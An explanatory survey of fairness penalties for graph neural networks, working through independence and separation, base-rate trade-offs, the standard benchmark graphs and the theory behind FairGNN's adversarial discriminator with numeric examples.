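# Fairness penalties for graph learners that leave the data unchanged, and whether they achieve independence and separation

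## Graph learners, group fairness targets and training penalties

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people linked by friendship, borrowers with similar accounts, or athletes who follow one another online. Each person is a node with a list of features, and each link is an edge. In node classification, the most common task, the model trains on nodes with known labels and predicts the labels of the rest. In link prediction, it estimates which pairs of nodes have an edge. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) lists credit scoring, recidivism prediction and recommendation among the uses of these models. In such settings, it matters if the predictions differ by race, sex or age.

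One family of methods leaves the graph, features and labels unchanged and only adds a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the model's output depends more on group membership. Below, A is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex; Y is the true label; Ŷ is the model's prediction; and h is the node representation, the vector of numbers that the model computes for a node and then turns into a prediction in its final layer.

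### Message passing and group homophily

Graph neural networks compute h by message passing. As Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, set it out, each layer first aggregates the current representations of a node's neighbours and then combines the result with the node's own. A simple layer has the form

h_v ← σ(W₁h_v + W₂ Σ h_u),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂, and σ is a nonlinear function. After k layers, h_v depends on nodes up to k steps away.

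A simple case has no weights, and each node takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Suppose five borrowers each have one feature, a savings score. Borrowers 1, 2 and 3 belong to group A = 0 and all know one another. Borrowers 4 and 5 belong to group A = 1 and know each other, and a fifth edge joins 3 to 4. The model does not receive A.

| Borrower | A | Savings score | Average taken over | h after one step |
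|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4, 5 | 6 |

Before the step, no cut-off on the savings score separates the groups, since borrower 2 scores higher than borrower 4. A lender who approves everyone above 4.5 accepts one of the three borrowers in the first group and one of the two in the second. After the step, a lender using the same cut-off rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second group. The cause is group homophily, the tendency of nodes with the same A to connect. Four of the five edges here connect borrowers in the same group, so each average draws mostly on one group's scores.

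The group means actually moved closer together, from 3 and 6 to about 3.1 and 5.5. But the spread within each group shrank by more. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a general version of this for random graphs in which each group's features follow a normal distribution around the group's own mean. Message passing increases their measure of bias whenever

(ν₁ − ν₂)² · min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1.

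Here ν₁ − ν₂ is the factor by which averaging shrinks the distance between the group means, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the numbers of nodes in a typical average in each group. Averaging over ζ nodes divides the variance by ζ, so if the squared distance between the means falls by a smaller factor, the groups become easier to tell apart. In the five-borrower example, the shrinkage factor is about 0.81 and the smaller of the two typical averages covers 2.5 nodes, which gives 0.81² × 2.5 ≈ 1.6. High homophily and large, dense graphs make the condition easier to meet. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and its measure of bias is an upper bound on the information about A in h.

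In *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) derived a related result for one layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard type that averages over neighbours. They put an upper bound on the probability that a node's representation lies more than a given distance from the value expected for its group. This bound falls exponentially as the node's number of neighbours increases, so well-connected nodes in the same group tend to have similar representations.

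Withholding A from the model is therefore not enough. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) leaves A out of the node features and still needs a separate step to pull the groups' representations together. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same reason as the example above, which is that repeated aggregation reinforces any correlation between A and the edges. However, averaging mostly sharpens differences that the features already contain. If both groups in the example had started with the same mean savings score, there would have been no distance between means to preserve. Homophily is also not the only source of structural bias, as *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) argues for link prediction.

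### Independence, separation and the gaps that measure them

Independence requires that Ŷ be statistically independent of A. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, which is also called statistical or demographic parity. Separation requires that Ŷ be independent of A among nodes with the same Y. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which is also called equalised odds. Unlike independence, separation lets the prediction depend on A, but only through the true label (Singer and Radinsky, 2021, *EqGNN*).

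Three numbers measure how far a model falls short of the group fairness targets. For example, a lender might apply its model to 200 applicants, with Y = 1 for those who would repay.

| Group | True label | Applicants | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Y = 1 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| A = 0 | Y = 0 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| A = 1 | Y = 1 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| A = 1 | Y = 0 | 70 | 7 | 10% |

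The parity gap, ΔSP, is the absolute difference in positive prediction rates between the groups. The model approves 60 of 100 applicants in the first group and 31 of 100 in the second, so ΔSP is 29 percentage points. The opportunity gap, ΔEO, is the absolute difference in true positive rates. These are 40/50 and 24/30, both 80%, so ΔEO is zero. The full equalised-odds gap is the larger of the true positive and false positive rate differences. The false positive rates are 20/50 and 7/70, so this gap is 30 percentage points.

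The model has a ΔEO of zero, but an applicant who will not repay is four times as likely to get a loan in the first group as in the second. A zero ΔEO is necessary for separation but not sufficient, and most of the literature reports nothing stronger. Dai and Wang used ΔSP and ΔEO in 2021, and *Grad2Fair* (2026) still calls them the common measures. Zhang and colleagues define their target as full separation but compute ΔEO on true positives only. Singer and Radinsky use the same symbol for the largest gap over all labels, so ΔEO figures are not always comparable between papers.

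ΔSP ignores which members of each group receive the positive predictions. Singer and Radinsky illustrate this with a college that admits qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another in equal proportions. In the lender's case, suppose the model approves 40 creditworthy applicants from the first group, and 10 creditworthy applicants and 30 who will default from the second. Both approval rates are 40%, so ΔSP is zero, but the true positive rates are 80% and 33%. An accurate model can also score badly on ΔSP. The base rates, meaning the shares of each group with Y = 1, are 50% and 30% here, so a model that predicted every label correctly would have a parity gap of 20 points and an equalised-odds gap of zero, which suggests that the two targets can conflict.

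None of the three gaps measures usefulness, so a constant predictor, which gives every node the same answer, scores zero on all of them. This happens in practice. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, trained Dai and Wang's fair learner on a small graph of basketball players and chose the training epoch by one of the rules in use. The chosen model, which had apparently put every player in the negative class, had an accuracy of 48%, an F1 score of 0, and gaps of exactly 0.00.

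That model still ranked players well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 80%, where 50% is chance, so its scores contained information that was lost at the cut-off. A fairness gap can also change depending on whether it is measured on scores or on predictions. Most models output a score between 0 and 1 and predict "yes" above 0.5. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the mean scores differ by only 0.02, but the whole first group gets a "yes" and the whole second group a "no". If the groups score 0.95 and 0.55 instead, everyone gets a "yes" despite a difference of 0.40 in the scores. Kariotakis and Konar measure the parity gap on thresholded predictions for node classification. For link prediction they measure it on scores, because that task usually ends in a ranking and has no natural cut-off, and they compare pairs of nodes from the same group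 with pairs from different groups.

### Adding a penalty to the training loss

Training with a fairness penalty minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_fair.

The task loss L_task is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true labels. L_fair could be as simple as the squared difference between the two groups' mean scores. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the weighted sum of the two terms. This requires a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, but a thresholded prediction stays constant until it suddenly flips, so the penalty generally acts on scores or representations instead. Because ΔSP and ΔEO are computed from thresholded predictions, a small penalty at the end of training does not guarantee a small gap.

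The weight λ sets how much the fairness penalty counts relative to accuracy. At zero, the model is an ordinary graph learner. At very high values, training tends to favor a constant predictor, which reduces the example penalty to zero however inaccurate it is. The formula does not determine which value to use, and Kariotakis and Konar complain that the weight needs extensive tuning. Methods with several penalties have several weights to choose, such as the three in Zhang and colleagues' method.

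Designers must also decide where the penalty applies. Penalising Ŷ targets the quantity that the gaps measure. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a plain baseline of this kind, which adds a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy at the model's output layer. Penalising h is more ambitious. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, give the argument for it. The final layer computes Ŷ from h alone, so Ŷ cannot contain more information about A than h does:

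0 ≤ I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; h),

where I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. If h contains nothing about A, then every classifier that uses only h satisfies independence. (They present this as a proof of counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction stay the same when a person's A changes, but the equation establishes independence.) The same reasoning delivers separation only if h is independent of A within each true label.

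However, a penalty on h may remove more information than it needs to. A representation can contain information about A that the final layer ignores, and erasing it may also erase information about Y. Partial success is also harder to interpret. For example, equal group means in h do not ensure equal predictions. Kariotakis and Konar prove a bound on the gap in scores that has a second term, for the spread of h within each group. Dai and Wang penalize both h and the predictions. Their penalty on h uses a discriminator, a second network that tries to detect A in h.

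A fairness penalty leaves the graph learner's inputs unchanged, even when a discriminator receives a randomly drawn dummy value A′ as well as the real sensitive attribute A. Some other methods rewire edges, mask features or change labels before training. NIFTY, by Agarwal and colleagues, makes altered copies of the graph during training by flipping A, adding noise to features and dropping edges.

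### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on node classification comes from six graphs. Dai and Wang assembled three of them. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples from a 2012 snapshot of Pokec, a Slovak social network; the sensitive attribute is the user's region, and the task is to predict the user's working field. NBA covers basketball players in the 2016–17 season, with edges from Twitter. Agarwal and colleagues built the other three, German, Credit and Bail (also called Recidivism), from tables of bank clients, card holders and defendants released on bail in US state courts. The tables had no edges, so they linked people whose features were similar enough. The edges therefore largely repeat information already in the features.

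The node and edge counts in the next table come from the teams that made the graphs. The shares of same-group edges come from Jiang and colleagues for Pokec and NBA and from Zhang and colleagues for the rest. The last column gives the share expected if edges were independent of A, calculated roughly from group sizes.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | A | Y | Same-group edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
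| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 882,765 | Region | Working field | 95% | 54% |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 | Region | Working field | 95% | 59% |
| NBA | 403 | 16,570 | US or overseas | Salary above median | 72% | 61% |
| German | 1,000 | 22,242 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk | 81% | 57% |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | Age 25 or under, or over 25 | Payment default or not | 96% | 84% |
| Bail | 18,876 | 321,308 | Race | Bail or no bail | 54% | 50% |

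About nine in ten of Credit's nodes belong to one age group, so most of its edges would fall within a group by chance, as the chance column shows. Its 96% therefore indicates less homophily than Pokec's similar figure. Bail has hardly any group homophily.

Edge counts vary between papers, and Qian and colleagues give lower figures for all six graphs. For German, Credit and Bail, the difference is exactly half the number of nodes, as would happen if the higher count included each node's link to itself. The difference is much larger for Pokec-z, where they count 617,958 edges and the higher figure is 882,765.

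Qian and colleagues also give the number of nodes by group and label for three of the graphs. The two groups' base rates, calculated from these counts, are 72% and 65% in German, 78% and 73% in Credit, and 41% and 34% in Bail. A perfect predictor would therefore have a parity gap of 5 to 8 points on each graph.

Experiments on these graphs give mixed support for the amplification that the theory predicts. Dai and Wang compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron, a network that uses each node's own features and no edges. On Pokec-z the GCN raised accuracy from 65.3% to 70.2%, but it also raised ΔSP from 3.8 to 9.9 points and ΔEO from 2.2 to 9.1. Both gaps also rose on Pokec-n and NBA. Qian and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own tuning and found that ΔSP rose less on Pokec-z, from 2.8 to 4.8 points, and fell on NBA, from 4.0 to 2.0. NBA is a weak test because its test set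 has some 200 players, about a quarter of them from overseas, so one changed prediction can move ΔEO by several points. Better evidence comes from a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes that Qian and colleagues generated with the four combinations of A and Y equally likely and with edge probabilities that favoured some combinations over others. Switching from the perceptron to the GCN on this graph raised ΔSP from 1.8 to 11.0 points.

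## When a predictor can satisfy independence, separation or both

### The base-rate conflict

A group's positive rate depends on its base rate, b, and on the model's true and false positive rates, TPR and FPR. Positive predictions go to some of the people with Y = 1 and, by mistake, to some of those with Y = 0, so

positive rate = TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b).

Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's positive rate from the other's then leaves

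ΔSP = |TPR − FPR| · |b₀ − b₁|.

For example, suppose that 60% of applicants in the first group would repay a loan and 30% in the second. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The approval rates are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Separation holds exactly, but the parity gap is 18 percentage points.

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. In the second case, the lender approves good and bad risks equally often, so the prediction contains no information about Y. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, note that exact parity and equalised odds generally hold at the same time only for constant classifiers. A classifier that approves everyone at random with the same probability also satisfies both, but its predictions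 are equally uninformative.

A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies separation, but its parity gap is the full 30 points.

The conflict depends on Y having only two values. Suppose 40% of applicants in one group are weak, 20% are average and 40% are strong, while in the other group 20% are weak, 60% are average and 20% are strong. A lender who approves no weak applicants, a random half of the average ones and all the strong ones approves 50% of each group and satisfies both independence and separation.

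With a yes-or-no label, a designer can still trade one violation against the other. If the two groups' error rates differ, the same algebra gives

ΔSP + equalised-odds gap ≥ |TPR − FPR| · |b₀ − b₁|,

where TPR and FPR are the rates in either group. In the loan example, the lender could close the parity gap by raising both rates in the second group by 18 points, to 98% and 38%, but this opens an equalised-odds gap of 18 points. Raising them by 9 points leaves 9 points of each. A method such as EAGNN, which penalises violations of both targets, has to settle on a compromise of this kind.

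The usual metrics, ΔSP and ΔEO, can both be zero when a predictor satisfies independence but violates separation. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the lender knows who will repay. In the first group, the lender approves all 60 creditworthy applicants and nobody else. In the second, the lender approves all 30 creditworthy applicants and 30 of the other 70. Both approval rates are 60% and both true positive rates are 100%, so ΔSP and ΔEO are zero. But the false positive rates are 0% and 43%, which violates separation. Low values of ΔSP and ΔEO are therefore not evidence that a model comes close to satisfying both independence and separation.

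The conflict is fairly mild on the standard graphs. Base rates in German, Credit and Bail differ between groups by only 5 to 8 points, so a model with TPR − FPR = 0.6 that satisfied separation would have a parity gap of about 3 to 5 points. A method could do well on both targets on these graphs and still have a much harsher trade-off between them in a population whose base rates differ more.

### The accuracy cost of independence

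If the base rates differ, equal positive rates force some errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in base rates:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Each error changes the number of positive predictions in a group by one, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions. If both groups have the same rate of positive predictions p, the two error rates in the loan example sum to at least |0.6 − p| + |0.3 − p|, which is never below 0.3. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or more.

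The inequality gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, but overall accuracy depends on group size and can stay high despite many errors in a small group. The lender who approved 60% of each group made no mistakes in the first and misjudged 30% of the second. If the second group contained a tenth of all applicants, the lender would still be right 97% of the time.

Zhao and Gordon (2022) show in the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the bound is tight. Given the best unconstrained classifier for each group, they construct a randomised classifier that satisfies independence with the lowest possible error. With more than two groups, the bound has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

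If a model satisfies independence only approximately, the minimum falls by the size of the parity gap:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − ΔSP.

These results hold for any classifier, including a graph neural network, but they give little indication of how much accuracy an imperfect model must lose. A model that is wrong 20% of the time in each group already has error rates that sum to 40 points, above the 30-point minimum in the loan example.

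Zhao and Gordon's experiment illustrates this. They used Adult, a table of US census records, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network with a discriminator that predicted sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the weight of the discriminator's term in the loss.

| Weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | ΔSP |
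|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight to 5 reduced the parity gap by almost 16 points and increased the overall error by only 0.9 points. At that weight, the group errors summed to 29.5 points, far above the theoretical minimum of 16.5. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the parity gap. The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed at about 11 points throughout, even as their rates of positive predictions became more equal.

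### When separation is attainable

A constant predictor always satisfies separation, so the question is whether a useful predictor can. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) studies this with unlimited data, which sets aside the problem of estimating rates from a finite sample. It also assumes that the recorded labels are unbiased.

A deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, satisfies separation only if, within each true label, the inputs that receive a "yes" happen to have the same total probability in every group. One of Tang and Zhang's examples has a single yes-or-no feature X besides A.

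| Group | Share with X = 1 if Y = 0 | Share with X = 1 if Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 40% | 60% |
| A = 1 | 70% | 20% |

Within a group, a deterministic rule that is not constant predicts "yes" either only when X = 1 or only when X = 0. In the first group, the FPR and TPR are then 40% and 60%, or 60% and 40%. In the second group, they are 70% and 20%, or 30% and 80%. No pair from the first group matches a pair from the second, so a deterministic predictor satisfies separation only if it is constant.

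A random rule does better. In the first group, it says "yes" exactly when X = 1. In the second group, it says "yes" with probability 0.28 when X = 1 and 0.68 when X = 0. The second group's FPR is then 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.40 and its TPR is 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.60, the same as in the first group. This is possible because choosing randomly among a group's deterministic rules can produce any weighted average of their (FPR, TPR) pairs.

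Tang and Zhang conclude that deterministic classifiers generally cannot attain equalised odds. This is too strong if the features are continuous, because a deterministic rule could then use the later decimal places of someone's income as a random number and reach any combination of error rates that a randomised rule can. But a neural network is unlikely to learn such a rule, and few people would consider it fairer than a randomised one.

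They also prove that a finished classifier can be made to satisfy separation by randomly changing some of its predictions, with odds that depend on A and on the original prediction. Their proof requires the classifier to be informative within every group, which overall accuracy does not guarantee. In the example above, they set the base rates at two thirds and one quarter, with 60% of people in the first group. The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, and is right 70% of the time. Its predictions contain no information about Y within either group, so changing them at random cannot produce a useful predictor that satisfies separation. The random rule that uses X is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant predictor.

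This is an extreme case of another of their results, which favours training-time methods. If both methods use the same loss, the best classifier that training can produce under exact separation is at least as accurate as one made by changing a finished classifier's yes-or-no answers. The advantage can disappear if the designer adjusts the underlying scores instead, because the scores contain more information than the answers. The result applies to the best possible solution, which training with a penalty may not reach.

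*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some data no predictor with equal true positive rates, even a randomized one, is more accurate than a constant one. Here is one of their examples, scaled to 800 loan applicants.

| A | X | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 75 |
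| 1 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 160 |

Approving everyone is right for 520 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule rejects only the first row and is right for 550, but its true positive rates are 36% and 100%. To equalise these rates without approving more of the first group, the lender would have to reject about 199 creditworthy applicants in the second. This would lose at least 137 correct decisions, while the rule gains only 30 over approving everyone. The same limit applies to separation, which requires equal true positive rates. The problem arises only when the features leave Y uncertain, because a perfect predictor satisfies separation with no loss of accuracy. *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (2024) gives a more general upper limit on accuracy, which depends on how large an equalised-odds gap the designer permits.

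Separation is harder to achieve in regression, where Y and Ŷ are continuous, because the whole distribution of predictions must match across groups at every value of Y. A deterministic formula can sometimes achieve it. For example, let X equal A plus standard normal noise, and let Y equal X plus independent standard normal noise. Among people with the same A and Y, X is normally distributed with mean (A + Y)/2 and constant variance. The prediction X − A/2 is therefore normally distributed with mean Y/2 and the same variance in both groups, so it satisfies separation.

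The trick relies on normal noise. Tang and Zhang prove that in linear models of this kind, no linear prediction that uses X satisfies separation unless both noise terms are normal. They also derive a condition for deterministic functions in general to satisfy separation. The condition is easy to meet if X is independent of A within each value of Y, but otherwise the function must closely match the data.

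A deterministic function gives each input a single number, so differences between the groups' inputs tend to carry through to the predictions. A random regressor has more freedom because it gives each input a distribution, and it can spread the predictions differently in each group until the results match. Tang and Zhang argue that this makes separation attainable under mild assumptions, but their proof has a gap. They find a function that meets the separation condition and then rescale it so that its probabilities sum to one, without showing that the rescaled function still meets the condition. Their theorem also guarantees only that the prediction depends on the inputs, not that it is informative about Y.

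Their simulations support the idea more than the theorem does. They gave a neural network random noise as an extra input and penalised dependence between its predictions and A given Y. With uniformly distributed noise in the data, a statistical test found no significant dependence in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for a deterministic network. The mean squared error was about 0.06 for both networks, up from 0.003 without the penalty. The random network's advantage held only when the test set was not too large compared with the training set, which suggests that some dependence remained.

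Random decisions also have a practical drawback. Tang and Zhang point out that a loan applicant rejected by chance could keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan, which would effectively make the random rule deterministic again. An ordinary graph neural network is deterministic after training, so a separation penalty is more likely to shrink the gap than to close it.

### From fair representations to fair predictions

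Many penalties act on the representation h and do not constrain the final classifier. If h is independent of A, so is any prediction computed from h alone, as Agarwal and colleagues argued. The guarantee fails if the classifier has any other input, such as the node's original features or its neighbours' representations.

Zhao and Gordon show that the parity gap of any classifier on h is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of h. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that h falls in any given set. With groups of equal size, the best possible discriminator guesses A correctly with probability (1 + distance)/2, so if no discriminator could exceed 55% accuracy, no classifier on h could have a parity gap above 10 percentage points. A trained discriminator that reaches only 55% does not guarantee this, because a stronger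 one might do better.

A classifier can satisfy independence even when h depends on A. Suppose h consists of two numbers, the first independent of A and the second equal to A. A classifier that uses only the first number satisfies independence, but anyone with access to h can read each person's group from the second. A small ΔSP is therefore no evidence that h is safe to use for another task.

For separation, the guarantee requires h to be independent of A within each true label. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove the corresponding inequality:

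I(A; Ŷ | Y) ≤ I(A; h | Y),

where the terms measure how much information Ŷ and h contain about A once Y is known. The converse fails here too, since a classifier can ignore the part of h that reveals A.

The base-rate conflict therefore also applies to representations. If Y has two values and the base rates differ, making h independent of A rules out separation for every informative classifier that uses h, while making h independent of A within each label rules out independence for those classifiers. The designer of the penalty has to choose between the two criteria before anyone trains a classifier on h.

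Benger and Ligett also show that requiring separation in h can limit how much information h contains about Y. As the permitted dependence of h on A within labels shrinks, the maximum information that h can contain about Y stays the same or falls, and each further equal reduction in dependence lowers that maximum by at least as much as the one before. No later classifier that uses only h can recover the lost information.

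## FairGNN: hiding the sensitive attribute from an adversary

Dai and Wang's FairGNN trains a graph neural network against a discriminator that predicts A from h. If no discriminator can do better than guessing, h is independent of A, and so is every prediction computed from h alone. FairGNN is therefore designed to achieve independence. Many later fair graph learners build on its design or are compared with it.

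### Adversarial debiasing and graph filters

Before the idea was applied to graphs, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) used it on tabular data in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. They trained a predictor, which computes a score Ŷ from a person's features, together with a discriminator, which predicts A from Ŷ. The discriminator receives only Ŷ when the goal is independence. When the goal is separation, it also receives Y, so Ŷ helps predict A only if it contains information about A that Y does not.

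Each training step moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_D.

Here L_P is the prediction loss, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_D. The first term makes the predictions more accurate, the second removes any movement that would also help the discriminator, and the third increases the discriminator's loss.

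Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell tested the separation version on Adult, the census dataset that Zhao and Gordon later used. The next table gives the results of that test, with the parity gap calculated from its counts.

| | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men | ΔSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 2.5% | 9.2% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 17.2 points | 86.0% |
| With discriminator | 6.5% | 7.0% | 44.6% | 43.5% | 10.0 points | 84.5% |

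FNR is the false negative rate, or one minus the true positive rate. The model came within about a point of separation and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. A parity gap of 10 points remained. Some gap was unavoidable because 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the test set had high incomes. The first models got stuck in local minima that were often closer to independence than to separation, and raising α steadily during training fixed this. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call the method "often touchy" because poor settings make it diverge.

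Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, moved the discriminator from the prediction to the node representation h. Their main application was recommendation, where a model may have to score millions of possible edges between users and films. Making each score independent of the user's gender separately is impractical, but if every score depends on the user only through h, making h independent of gender makes every score independent of it too. Their model passes h through a filter, a small network trained against a discriminator for one sensitive attribute. Averaging the outputs of several filters produces a representation meant to hide several attributes, so each user could choose which ones the recommender should ignore.

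Bose and Hamilton also used a stricter check from earlier work on fair representations. After training, they froze the filters and trained a new classifier to predict A from the filtered representations. On MovieLens, a set of a million film ratings, this classifier's area under the ROC curve for gender was 0.712 without filters and 0.511, close to chance, with them. The error of the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01, or about 17%. The filters did less well on Freebase, a graph of facts about the world, where the three attributes remained fairly easy to predict, at 0.77 to 0.81, even though the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. They had built those attributes from entity types, which probably matter a great deal for predicting edges.

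### FairGNN's losses and training

FairGNN applies a discriminator to h in node classification and adds a second penalty on Ŷ. The graph network computes h for each node, and a final layer turns it into a score ŷ between 0 and 1. If A is missing for most nodes, a helper network estimates it, but the formulas below treat A as known. There are three losses:

L_C = −E[Y log ŷ + (1 − Y) log(1 − ŷ)],

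L_A = E[log D(h) | A = 1] + E[log(1 − D(h)) | A = 0],

L_R = |Cov(A, ŷ)| = |E[(A − E[A])(ŷ − E[ŷ])]|.

L_C is the cross-entropy on labelled nodes. In L_A, D(h) is the discriminator's predicted probability that A = 1. L_A is close to zero when the discriminator assigns each node's true group a probability near one, and it equals −log 4, or about −1.39, when the discriminator outputs one half for every node. L_R is zero when the two groups have the same mean score.

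The discriminator's training raises L_A, while the graph network's training lowers

L_C + αL_R + βL_A.

Dai and Wang subtract L_A in their final objective, which is correct only if L_A there means the discriminator's cross-entropy, the negative of the quantity above. They also swap the roles of α and β in their sensitivity analysis, so a reader who copies the weights should check which penalty each one multiplies.

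Training alternates between the two networks. One gradient step updates the graph network and its final layer while the discriminator stays fixed. In this step, the gradient of L_A passes back through the discriminator to h, and from there to the message-passing weights. The next step improves the discriminator on the current representations while the graph network stays fixed. After training, prediction requires only the graph network and its final layer.

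Because the edges stay fixed, the graph network can hide A only by changing how it uses the features. In the earlier example of five borrowers, one step of message passing produced savings averages of 3 to 3.25 in one group and 5 to 6 in the other. If the model could only multiply these averages by a weight, only a weight of zero would hide the group, and it would also erase the savings. A model with many features can instead shrink the weights on features whose neighbourhood averages differ most between the groups and keep the rest.

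### The optimal discriminator

The theory behind L_A comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. FairGNN replaces the real and generated images with the representations of the two groups.

Let p₁(h) and p₀(h) be the densities of h in the groups A = 1 and A = 0. For a fixed graph network, the best discriminator maximises

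p₁(h) log D(h) + p₀(h) log(1 − D(h))

separately at each value of h. Setting the derivative with respect to D(h) to zero gives p₁/D = p₀/(1 − D), so

D*(h) = p₁(h) / (p₁(h) + p₀(h)).

Substituting this back into L_A gives

L_A = E₁[log(p₁/(p₁ + p₀))] + E₀[log(p₀/(p₁ + p₀))],

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over the two groups. Writing m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 for the average of the two densities takes a factor of one half out of each logarithm, which leaves

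L_A = −log 4 + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₀‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p₁, p₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p₁ and p₀ are the same distribution, which means that h is independent of A. So against a perfect discriminator, a graph network that minimises L_A minimises the distance between the two groups' distributions of h, and it reaches the minimum exactly when h is independent of A. If L_A averages over all nodes instead of weighting the groups equally, the same calculation gives the mutual information I(A; h) minus a constant, which is also minimised when h is independent of A.

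For example, suppose h has only two values, "low" and "high", and 80% of nodes in the first group are low, compared with 40% in the second. The best discriminator gives a low node a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3 of belonging to the second group and a high node a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 3/4. L_A is then −1.21 and the divergence is 0.086, on a scale from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69.

A divergence of 0.086 looks small, but a classifier that approves every high node approves 20% of one group and 60% of the other. The general relation follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For any classifier that uses only h,

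ΔSP ≤ √(2·JSD).

In the example, this limit is about 42 points, close to the actual gap of 40. Because the limit depends on the square root of the divergence, even a small divergence left at the end of training can allow a sizeable gap. If the best discriminator's L_A is 0.01 above its minimum, the divergence is 0.005, and a classifier on h could still have a parity gap of up to 10 points.

Dai and Wang prove that FairGNN satisfies independence if the game between the two networks reaches its global optimum. Since A may be an estimate, they need two further assumptions. Among nodes with the same real A, the estimate must be independent of h, and the estimate must carry some information about the real A. Then, if h has the same distribution in both estimated groups, it also has the same distribution in both real ones.

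Reaching the global optimum requires a discriminator flexible enough to represent D*, training that finds D*, and a graph network that reduces the divergence to zero. The theorem also considers L_A without the task loss. If base rates differ, representations that differ between the groups usually give a lower L_C, so the minimum of the combined loss will generally leave some divergence. Bose and Hamilton state this explicitly in their own theorem, where the mutual information between h and A goes to zero as the penalty's weight goes to infinity. They add that a constant representation also solves the game in that limit.

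### What a failing discriminator proves

FairGNN's experiments used a linear discriminator, which turns a weighted sum of the components of h into a probability and is much weaker than D*. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. Even if FairGNN's discriminator did no better than a constant guess, this would establish only that the group means are equal.

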